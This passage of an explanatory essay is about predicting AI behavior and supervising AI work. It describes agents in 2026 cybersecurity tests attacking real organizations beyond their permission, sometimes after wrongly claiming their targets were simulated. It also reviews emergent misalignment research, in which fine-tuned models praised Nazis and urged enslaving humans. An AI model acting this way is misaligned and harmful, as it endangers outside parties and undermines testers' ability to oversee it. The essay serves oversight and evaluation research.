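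It also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. When asked for its thoughts on AI, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans. It gave dangerous advice to people who said they were bored, and sometimes praised Nazis. Across eight test questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-4.1, about 50% of answers were misaligned.

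Small changes to the training data made a big difference. When users in the examples asked for insecure code, say for a computer security class, the fine-tuned model showed almost no misalignment, even though the code was the same. Betley and colleagues take this to mean that the apparent intention behind the code matters as well as the code itself. But they also found misalignment after training only on number sequences, many of which contained numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

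Models also gave more misaligned answers when they had to write them in a format that resembled the training data. Some models that had seemed fine on the ordinary questions gave misaligned answers when they had to reply as Python code. A tester who used only the ordinary questions would have wrongly predicted that these models would behave well in a setting that differed mainly in its formatting.

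The researchers found this by accident. They had trained the insecure-code models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned behavior. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Jan Betley, who says the researchers asked the models whether they were aligned with human values and got surprisingly low scores. They then checked whether the models really were misaligned.

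### What researchers expected

Before publishing, the researchers surveyed other researchers who didn't know the results. Owain Evans, who led the project, wrote in a post quoted by thezvi that participants saw a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results "highly surprising", especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans calls it "a little survey" and says he isn't aware of any theory that would have predicted the result.

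This is reasonable evidence that the finding surprised specialists, but it doesn't measure how well they predict. Evans's descriptions don't include the number of participants or their ratings. Participants rated how surprising results were instead of giving probabilities, and someone who would find each of 20 possible results surprising may still be right that 19 of them won't happen.

The survey is most useful as a defense against hindsight, because people who know how an experiment turned out tend to think they would have predicted it. When the paper appeared, many people on Twitter called the result obvious. One told Evans that deliberately training a model to act against people's interests in one area would naturally have wider effects. Evans could reply that researchers had been asked beforehand and had not expected it.

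The reviewers for *Nature* disagreed about this too. In the *Peer Review File*, one referee calls the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising". Another report first refers to "an unexpected generalisation effect", but after the paper had been revised it says that the result "isn't surprising". The reason it gives is a 2024 finding that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether the model refuses requests, so a narrow dataset could plausibly switch off refusal everywhere. (The referee had mentioned the same line of research in the first report, so this may be less of a change of mind than it looks.)

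The 2024 finding would not have been enough to predict emergent misalignment. The models trained on insecure code still mostly refused harmful requests, but they answered harmless ones differently. Models that the researchers trained to comply with harmful requests showed the opposite pattern and didn't develop the same broad misalignment. In a case like this, an explanation made after the event can sound convincing and still lead to the wrong prediction.

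Some people made relevant predictions in advance, but a prediction has to be fairly specific to be very useful. One commenter, Colin Fraser, wrote that he had predicted the result and was surprised anyway. According to thezvi, Fraser had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would affect others in unpredictable ways. He was right, but his prediction wouldn't have led anyone to expect a model trained on bad code to praise Hitler.

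A commenter known as Janus did better, predicting shortly after the first paper came out, and without having read it, that the effect would be weaker in weaker models and stronger in stronger models of a similar kind. Two months later, Evans (2025) reported in a conference talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1. Specialists may therefore be much better at predicting how a known phenomenon will vary than at predicting that it exists. One correct prediction is very weak evidence for this, though the idea would fit the other evidence on learning from observation.

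### Predicting it after the discovery

Researchers have studied emergent misalignment intensively since then and now know more about when it will occur. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial set of tasks to test how far misalignment spreads. The researchers first measured how accurately an aligned model performed each task, then trained it on bad answers in a single domain. Misalignment spread to other domains much more from tasks the model had originally learned well. Developers can therefore measure a model's accuracy before training to help predict the spread, but so far only for artificial tasks.

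Other results give reason not to trust such patterns too soon. In the experiments behind *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of good examples at first seemed to remove misalignment almost immediately. But the good and bad examples had responses of different lengths, which largely explained the quick recovery. When the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning the same, they could repeatedly switch models between misaligned and aligned behavior. Anyone who had predicted the next experiment from the first one would have relied on the wrong feature.

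The kind of prediction also matters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, and that a low overall rate can hide large changes in particular behaviors. A researcher might correctly forecast that 5% of a model's answers will be misaligned without knowing whether to expect rude remarks or lies about its own work. For someone deciding what the model may do unsupervised, the type of misalignment is usually more important than the rate.

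Even with a precise description of a model's behavior, people can't be sure how it will answer on a single attempt. Evans says in the interview that a misaligned model may give an aligned answer to a question and then a misaligned answer when asked again. A tester who asks each question once could easily miss the misalignment. Repeating the training on the same data also produces models that are misaligned to different degrees.

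Insecure code is an artificial example, because few developers would train a product on it. But Evans also describes a case from ordinary practice. AI companies train some internal models to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure what the models could do without safeguards. Anthropic found that its models of this kind had become somewhat malicious. The people who had built the models and were using them in their work had not intended this and at first hadn't noticed it.

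### Agents that left the test

In the cases so far, researchers changed the model. A model can also surprise specialists when only its setting changes, as happened in several incidents with agents in 2026.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests what advanced models can do, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published the following month, describes some of the agents acting without permission against real people and organizations outside the test. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026). Also that month, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* lists that attack among the incidents disclosed before AISI's.

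AISI didn't publish a prediction made before the test, so nobody can score how well its staff predicted the agents' behavior. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) mentions that giving agents internet access was standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests at the time and no longer is. This change suggests the staff hadn't expected agents to use the access in this way.

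The behavior was also inconsistent. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10, out of its 43 runs. A tester who watched only five runs of Mythos 5 would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no unsanctioned action. Even if she had known the exact rate, she couldn't have predicted which of the next five runs would include it.

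AISI's follow-up investigation suggests that asking an agent what would be acceptable is an unreliable way to predict what it will do. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model in simulated versions of the original test and also asked it directly about them. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

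A model's correct answer about whether an act is harmful did not reliably predict whether the model would commit it. Unlike a misleading explanation, the answer could be right about the exact situation, yet the model could still act against it. Asking an agent about its limits may still be worthwhile because the answer can reveal a misunderstanding, but a reassuring answer is much less useful.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often claimed that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. This makes tests in sealed environments hard to interpret. An agent that attacks only because it believes everything around it is simulated would behave the same in a sealed test as one that would attack real people just as readily. The tester is in the same position as the observer of the medical AI, who can't tell two world models apart until the environment changes. Järviniemi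 and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence of a problem even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems sensible, because a model that relies on invalid reasons may reach the same conclusion when its targets are real.

### Counting only the surprises

People report incidents like these but rarely write about an agent that did what its testers expected. A list of surprises can therefore show that specialists are sometimes badly wrong, but not how often.

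Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

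Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. But most of those transcripts came from situations where such an incident could hardly have happened, so that rate understates how common the behavior is where it is possible. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four incidents, or about one in 47,000. Those transcripts came from cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought Claude might have had internet access. In AISI's test, the rate for Mythos 5 was about one in five.

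| Runs or transcripts counted | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wide search | 4 in about 481 million | 1 in 120 million |
| Anthropic's search of cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | 3 in about 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| AISI's challenge, all models | 10 in 122 | 1 in 12 |
| AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 only | 9 in 43 | 1 in 5 |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because they cover different models, the severity of the incidents varies, and an automated search can miss cases. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts. The count also depends on whether it covers runs or attacks, and Constellation Research's headline figure for AISI's test is 19 attacks. Still, the table shows how much a forecast depends on which past cases the forecaster treats as comparable. Someone who had used the one-in-120-million figure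 as her base rate for AISI's test would have been confident that nothing would happen. She needed the rate for a particular model in a particular setting, which nobody had before the test.

Emergent misalignment became famous because it was surprising, so it doesn't represent the experiments that specialists typically try to predict. To measure how well they predict, someone would have to collect their probabilities for a large set of experiments before they were run, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and then score every prediction. The survey that Evans described was a partial step toward this because it mixed the real results with other plausible ones. Researchers could build on it by running the other experiments on the list.

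## Statistical and AI tools that predict model behavior

Statistical tools can help people predict a model's behavior. A tool can learn from thousands of the model's past successes and failures, far more than any user could remember, and some tools also use information that users never see, such as the model's internal activity. These tools can be quite accurate on the kinds of task they have learned from. Like people, they are less accurate on new kinds of task, though some lose much less accuracy than others.

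### Scoring tasks and models on the same scales

The developer can't predict much about a model's performance on a security review from its record of bug fixes, because she has no common measure for the two tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides one with a method called ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels). *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

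ADeLe first has GPT-4o follow written guides to score each question on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more ability: how unusual it is, and how long it would take a competent person. A separate score gives the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options. GPT-4o's scores closely matched those that a group of five people settled on.

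Human performance anchors the levels. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) explain that at level 3, one could be more than 95% sure that at least one person in a sample of 1,000 would answer correctly. Each further level multiplies the sample by ten. ADeLe therefore starts from human difficulty, as people do when they project it onto AI, but it separates that difficulty into many kinds and measures how well each model handles each kind.

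That measurement is the model's ability profile. The researchers tested 15 language models on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. For each scale, they took the questions that were no more demanding on any other scale and plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand. A model's ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding harder questions to a test would lower the model's accuracy but shouldn't change this number.

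To predict success, one compares the profile with the demands of a new task. Suppose the developer's model has an ability of 5 in logical reasoning and 3 in formal sciences, which include computer science. A simple formula from the supplement gives a chance of success for each demand:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − demand))

This is 50% when the ability equals the demand. One version of the formula then combines the chances by taking their geometric mean, which for two demands is the square root of their product. With invented numbers, and leaving out the other scales:

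| | Model's ability | Bug fix: demand | Bug fix: chance | Security review: demand | Security review: chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 5 | 3 | 88% | 3 | 88% |
| Formal sciences | 3 | 1 | 88% | 5 | 12% |
| Combined | | | 88% | | 32% |

The model reasons well enough for both jobs, but the review requires knowledge two levels above the model's ability. An ordinary average would have given the review a 50% chance, as if good reasoning could largely make up for the missing knowledge. The 32% estimate is also unreliable, because this version's predicted probabilities were off by about 21 percentage points on average when the researchers tested it on all 15 models.

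A random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, is trained on each model's past results to improve predictions. It uses the 18 demand levels and the guessing score to learn which shortfalls matter most for that model. Training takes about four seconds on a laptop processor.

### Familiar tasks, new tasks and new benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues also scored the same predictor on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, a comparison researchers have rarely made with human predictors. For familiar tasks, they trained it on some questions from each task and tested it on the rest. For new tasks, they left whole tasks out of the training, and for new benchmarks, they left out every task from a given test collection.

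The researchers compared ADeLe with two predictors that work from a question's wording. One uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that roughly capture how words are used. The other is a small Llama model that they fine-tuned to predict success. The fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model whose success was being predicted.

The table gives two measures. AUROC measures how well a predictor tells successes from failures. It is the chance that the predictor gives a higher score to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated chance of success and the actual success rate. These are the preprint's averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

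| Predictor | Measure | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | AUROC | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | AUROC | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| ADeLe | Calibration error | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | Calibration error | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.121 |
| Word embeddings | Calibration error | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.114 |

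On familiar tasks, ADeLe and the fine-tuned Llama model were equally good at distinguishing questions a model would answer correctly from those it would get wrong. On new benchmarks, ADeLe lost about 27% of its lead over guessing, the Llama model lost 44%, and the embeddings lost all of theirs. For GPT-4o, the embeddings' AUROC fell to 0.40, so they tended to give higher scores to questions it got wrong than to those it got right. They had probably learned which words went with success in the old benchmarks, and those associations did not hold in the new ones. On unfamiliar tasks, a question's demands seem to predict success better than its wording.

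ADeLe's predictions worsened more on new benchmarks for some models than for others. Its AUROC for GPT-4o fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. This suggests that ADeLe may also struggle to predict how today's leading models perform on new tasks, since they also reason at length. The researchers attribute the declines to the training questions, which cover only some combinations of demands and include too few that the strongest models fail. They expect a broader set of questions to make predictions on new tasks as good as those on familiar ones. It might, but part of the improvement would come from fewer tasks being new to ADeLe.

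Some of the predictive power has little to do with ability. A predictor that used only the scores for unusualness, length and guessing had an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. But ADeLe doesn't depend on these scores, since leaving them out lowered its AUROC by less than 0.02 in each setting.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks. The closest figure in the preprint is an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, which is for familiar tasks and does not measure accuracy.

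ADeLe also covers only text questions with gradable answers. It leaves out images, which caused models a lot of trouble in the German medical exams, and includes little of the long, interactive work that agents do. Its scales also need extending, because the best models of early 2025 already answered many of the level-5 questions.

### Predicting other runs from one run

ADeLe makes its prediction before the model has done anything. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, start instead from one finished run and predict what would happen in others. Their tool, a behavior forecaster, reads the prompt, the model's written reasoning and its answer. They trained separate forecasters for two quantities:

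- Rerun consistency is the chance that the model would give the same answer if it ran again on the same prompt.
- Counterfactual sensitivity is how much less often the model would give that answer if a particular part of the prompt were missing.

A user could use a good forecast of rerun consistency to judge how well a single attempt represents the model's behavior, but not whether the answer is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

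Levy and colleagues trained each forecaster from a copy of the model it had to predict. The training data needed no human labeling because they ran the model ten times on each prompt, and ten more times on each version with a part removed, then counted the answers. If six of the other nine runs gave the same answer as a given run, the correct forecast of that run's consistency was 67%. The prompts were math word problems, factual claims to check against Wikipedia, and logic puzzles.

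The forecasters beat much larger models that read the same runs. For Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, the forecaster's predictions of consistency had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the measured values, compared with 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.22 for GPT-5.4. For sensitivity, the correlations were 0.65, 0.52 and 0.42, respectively. The forecaster also used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The researchers expect people to read a model's reasoning much as Claude and GPT did, but they didn't test any people.

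The written reasoning was important for predicting consistency but not sensitivity. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, the main model in the study, removing the reasoning cut the correlation for consistency from 0.57 to 0.32. The correlation for sensitivity fell only from 0.72 to 0.71 when the rest of the input kept the same arrangement.

To test the forecasters on new material, the researchers trained them on two of the three kinds of prompt and tested them on the third, then gave them a short round of further training on the third kind:

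| Kind of prompt left out | Consistency: before further training | Consistency: after | Sensitivity: before further training | Sensitivity: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Math problems | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Before the further training, forecasts of consistency were poor on factual claims and math problems and useless on logic puzzles. Forecasts of sensitivity were better. Further training helped in every case, but it required many repeated runs on the new material, so that material was no longer new. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how well forecasters work on tasks very different from the ones the forecasters were trained on.

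### Asking the model to predict itself

Asking a model how likely it is to be right would take far fewer resources. In work from 2022 that Zhou and colleagues review, Saurav Kadavath and others had models estimate the chance that a given answer was correct. They also trained models to estimate their chance of answering a question correctly without considering any particular answer. Research since then has consistently found models overconfident.

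In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) looked for a better question to ask models than how confident they are. They gave 12 models 38 tasks in eight areas, including coding, science and understanding people. After each attempt, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other measures, including the effort the task took, its ability to do the task, and how pleasant the task was. The researchers treat the ratings purely as signals and don't claim that a model experiences effort. About half of the study used standard tasks from an older collection, and the rest used tasks from benchmarks that challenged leading models.

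Ratings of effort and ability generally separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. Using each model's most informative rating instead of confidence raised AUROC by these amounts on average:

| Models | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 0.101 | 0.067 |
| Open | 0.084 | 0.089 |

These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because a rating picked as the best of seven after seeing the results will usually beat one chosen in advance. But effort and ability repeatedly performed best. Effort was most informative on tasks that required a lot of reasoning, while ability and confidence worked better on tasks that mostly required recall.

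Models gave these ratings after attempting the task, so the ratings are closer to detecting an error than to predicting one. The researchers report that ratings of effort and ability were also more reliable than confidence when models gave them before the attempt. The better ratings remained useful as tasks got harder in this study, but hard tasks aren't necessarily novel, and the study didn't test the ratings on increasingly unfamiliar tasks.

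Models don't seem to have much of an advantage in predicting their own outputs either. When Levy and colleagues had OLMo read one of its own runs and make the same forecasts, it did considerably worse than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. OLMo is a far smaller model, so it may just be worse at interpreting runs. In the tests of self-explanations, a model's own explanation was only slightly more useful than one from an unrelated model.

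### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers can also bypass what a model reports and measure the activity inside it. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded this activity, a long list of numbers, just after a model had read a question and before it began to answer. They averaged the numbers for questions the model went on to get right, averaged them again for those it got wrong, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, w, is a direction from likely failure to likely success. The score for a new question depends on how far its activity, h, lies along that direction from the midpoint of the two averages, m:

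score = (h − m) · w / |w|

Researchers call a simple predictor like this a linear probe. On trivia questions like those it was trained on, the probe did slightly worse than the best predictor that saw only the wording. On new kinds of factual question, it beat the best alternative, including the model's stated confidence, by 10 to 22 AUROC points for the birth years of notable people and by 5 to 18 points for which country a city is in. As with ADeLe, testing only on familiar questions would have favored the tool that did worse on new ones.

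The probe failed completely on school math word problems, as did every other method in the study. This is probably because a word problem takes several steps, and the model may go wrong on any of them after the probe has taken its reading. Arithmetic itself can't be the cause, since the probe worked well on simple sums. Consistent with this explanation, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that a linear probe's AUROC was only 0.64 when a version of the open model GPT-OSS reasoned at length. A more flexible probe reached 0.76, so some of the information was still there in a more complicated form. But flexible probes did even worse than linear ones on the related task of predicting the model's success rate.

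### Which rule a model will follow on unfamiliar data

Internal activity might also show which world model a system has when its behavior doesn't. Bellot and colleagues' observer couldn't tell because two different world models could produce identical choices in the environment she had watched. If the two produce different internal activity, she could tell them apart before the environment changes.

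Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this idea on 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each one learned to label sequences of parentheses as valid or invalid. A sequence is valid under the counting rule if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to close an opening one that came before it. Every training sequence satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could label them all correctly by following either rule.

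The counting rule accepts a sequence like `())(()` because it has three of each parenthesis, but the nesting rule rejects it because the second closing parenthesis has nothing to close. When the researchers tested the networks on such sequences, some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few single-layer networks instead accepted any sequence that began with an opening parenthesis. They hadn't done this on familiar data, where it would have caused many errors, so nobody could have discovered it by observing them on that data.

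To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention heads, which determine how strongly it draws on each position in the input. In some networks, a head reliably identified the positions where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones. Networks with a head that did this on familiar data usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar data. The pattern held among two-layer and three-layer networks separately, so size alone didn't explain it. The researchers found a similar pattern in 79 networks that learned to turn English statements into questions.

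The heads predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule even when they didn't cause it to. When the researchers forced the networks to spread their attention evenly, networks with one type of head followed the rule less often, which suggests those heads supported it. Networks with the other type followed it more often, so those heads had been hindering it. A warning sign can therefore be useful without being a cause, but someone who mistook it for a cause and tried to remove it could make the behavior worse.

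There are good reasons to doubt that this would work as well on a large language model. Li and colleagues could check that the heads correlated with the rule across hundreds of networks, whereas a developer usually has one model to predict. They also knew the two candidate rules, so they knew what kind of trace to look for, but hardly anyone would have known to look for emergent misalignment before it was discovered. The researchers add that single attention heads matter less in larger models. Even in their small networks, a quarter of the heads of one type changed their behavior on unfamiliar data.

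### Harmful and unusual actions

Most of these tools predict whether an answer will be right or whether it will stay the same, not how an agent will behave. ADeLe has no scale for behavior. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by an ADeLe co-author, describes extending it to propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways) as a future development that could help with alignment. Levy and colleagues cite other researchers' tools for predicting refusals, dishonesty and rare behaviors, which come closer to predicting an agent's behavior. Their own method could in principle forecast any behavior that can be labeled automatically, but they tested it only on answers to questions.

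Rare behavior is also harder to predict because a predictor needs many examples to learn what precedes it. In Anthropic's search of cybersecurity tests, serious incidents turned up about once in 47,000 transcripts. At that rate, a set of 16,108 transcripts, matching the number of questions in ADeLe, would have a 29% chance of containing at least one. The rate can be far higher in a particular setting, as it was in AISI's challenge, but researchers have to find that setting before they can collect the examples.

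It is also unclear whether these tools would help people predict better. Zhou and colleagues describe the results of Carlini's forecasting game as only marginally better than chance, and suggest that ability profiles may help users. But the AUROC figures above measure a random forest's predictions, not those of a person looking at a profile. A user might misread the profile, or trust her own experience with the model instead. Researchers could test this by giving some users a model's profile and others only its past results, then asking both groups to predict its success on tasks that neither had seen it do.

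## What this implies for oversight in new domains

The developer can draw on her agent's record, its explanations and perhaps a statistical tool, but she still has to decide how closely to supervise its first security review. Before the agent starts, she has to judge whether its chance of success is above her deployment threshold. While it works, she has to notice when something is going wrong, which is hard if she doesn't know what this agent normally does in a security review. When it finishes, she has to decide whether to check all of the review, part of it or none of it.

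She also has to decide how much the agent's record on bug fixes should count. A good record justifies checking its security reviews less closely only if anything that would make it fail at a review would also have made it fail at fixing bugs.

People may relax their oversight without asking whether they should. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its work without evaluating it carefully. One described checking closely at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some users did this deliberately on low-stakes work, which is often sensible. Others realized only afterwards that they had stopped checking, for example when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

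### Spending a limited review budget

An invented example shows how much reviewers can gain from knowing which tasks to check. An organization gives an agent 1,000 tasks. The agent gets 2% of the 900 routine tasks wrong and 25% of the 100 novel ones. That makes 43 errors, 18 on routine tasks and 25 on novel ones. Reviewers have time to check 100 tasks, and they catch 40% of the errors in those tasks.

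| Tasks the reviewers check | Errors in those tasks | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 novel tasks | 25 | 10 |
| 50 novel and 50 routine tasks | 13.5 | 5.4 |
| 100 tasks chosen at random | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 tasks that look hard to people but have an average error rate | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 routine tasks | 2 | 0.8 |

Reviewers who check the novel tasks catch almost six times as many errors as reviewers who choose tasks at random. Catching 10 errors by random checking would take about 580 reviews. Even reviewers who never missed an error would catch only about four if they chose at random, so in this example, which tasks reviewers check matters more than how well they spot errors.

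The reviewers who pick hard-looking tasks do no better than chance, though they probably feel that they are using their judgment. Roughly the same thing would have happened with ChatGPT and the school mathematics problems. Human difficulty would have been a better guide in the German medical exams, where questions that were hard for students were two to three times as likely as the average question to be hard for models. With the same advantage here, reviewers would find about 9 to 13 errors, which is much more than they would find by checking at random but only about half of what they would find by checking the novel tasks.

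The example assumes that every error is equally harmful and that someone can tell which tasks are novel. Even the best choice in the table misses 33 errors, including all 18 on routine tasks, and one of those might be the most harmful. Reviewers also need some random checks to discover when a supposedly routine task has changed. If they used 20 of the 100 checks for this, they would miss about two of the 10 errors they would otherwise catch.

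### Whether reviewers catch the errors in front of them

The 40% catch rate is invented, but it is close to a figure in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). The study collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. Sampura Research led the work, with co-authors at Stanford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. The researchers used the most common answer among three people as the human answer.

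People working alone answered about 62.5% of the questions correctly, and a Claude Sonnet model about 65.3%. But they often made different mistakes. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

The researchers then tested two kinds of AI help. In one, Sonnet offered its three best answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, a Gemini model split the question into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

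| | Three answers from Sonnet | Question split up by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy where the model was wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| The same, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change in accuracy where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Overall accuracy, without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Overall accuracy, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |

With help, people agreed with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an organization that tracked only accuracy would not notice that its reviewers had become much worse at catching the model's errors. If the two rates for Sonnet applied to the 25 errors on novel tasks in the invented example, reviewers would catch about nine without help and five with it.

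People often failed to choose the right answer even when it was among the alternatives they saw. In the tasks about lying, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of the three was right, people who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time. The effects also varied a lot between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but showing the three answers lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions.

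These comparisons don't establish that the help caused the changes. The researchers collected the groups' answers in separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random. They also judged whether the model was wrong by its standalone answer, which may differ from the advice a person saw. On two sets of questions, the standalone models could search the web but the assistants couldn't. People without help never saw the model's answer, so the 36.7% is how often they answered correctly when the model was wrong, not how often they spotted its mistake.

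Other experiments also suggest that showing a person an error isn't enough. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomized experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they thought an AI had given it. In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias*, people researched a system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

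Reviewers might catch more errors if they form their own judgment before seeing the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting a person's judgment and an AI's judgment independently and then comparing them, and reports that this makes decisions more accurate. But this requires a person to do the task too. The developer could do this for one part of a security review, but not for everything her agent produces.

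### When understanding the system doesn't help

Teaching overseers how a system works seems a natural way to prepare them. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use one, and the other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it generated and filtered its suggestions. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter with the assistant, which offered up to five suggestions at a time. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

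People who watched the longer video knew more about how the assistant worked, as intended, but their letters contained more errors. They also accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The two groups' letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and the difference between the groups in the share that were flawed could easily be due to chance. In a pilot with eight people, the difference was in the opposite direction. The short-video group also had a higher share of native English speakers (67% against 42%), although the researchers found no sign that this explained why the other group accepted more flawed suggestions.

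The longer video explained how the assistant produced text but not where it was likely to make mistakes, so someone could understand the explanation without learning when to expect errors. The drivers in Beggiato's simulator, by contrast, became more careful in the right situations after reading about specific problems with their cruise control. This suggests that overseers need to know which cases go wrong more than how the system works, though the two studies are too different to establish this.

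Knowing that an assistant makes mistakes may not be enough to keep them out of the finished work. All participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions contained errors, but some errors still ended up in the letters. Rismani and colleagues note that a person writing under time pressure may reasonably care more about finishing than about getting every comma right.

### Correcting feedback for what people believe

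Mistaken beliefs about an AI system can also affect its training. Many developers train models on human feedback, rewarding behavior that evaluators rate highly. In an early experiment, evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, and their good ratings rewarded the wrong behavior.

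Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the feedback to what the evaluator believes the AI did. They assume that a person values behavior by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, and adds up the value of each one:

feedback = sum of (how far she believes each feature is present × its value to her)

true value = sum of (how far each feature is really present × its value to her)

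Suppose an evaluator cares only about whether the hand grasped the ball. She is 80% sure it did and gives it 8 points, so a grasp must be worth 10 points to her (0.8 × 10 = 8). The hand was actually only held in front of the ball, which is worth 0 to her, but ordinary training would have treated it as worth 8.

This works only if the developer knows what the evaluator believed. Nobody can write down all of a person's concepts and beliefs, but Lang and Forré prove that a broader model is enough if it "covers" the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building it from the internal activity of a large AI model. To imitate what people miss, a developer might prompt that model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They describe this as the most speculative part of the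 proposal.

The feedback also has to be varied enough to reveal how good or bad each feature is. The method is sure to work only if evaluators at least sometimes notice every bad feature that can occur. If they never notice one, their feedback contains no information about how bad it is.

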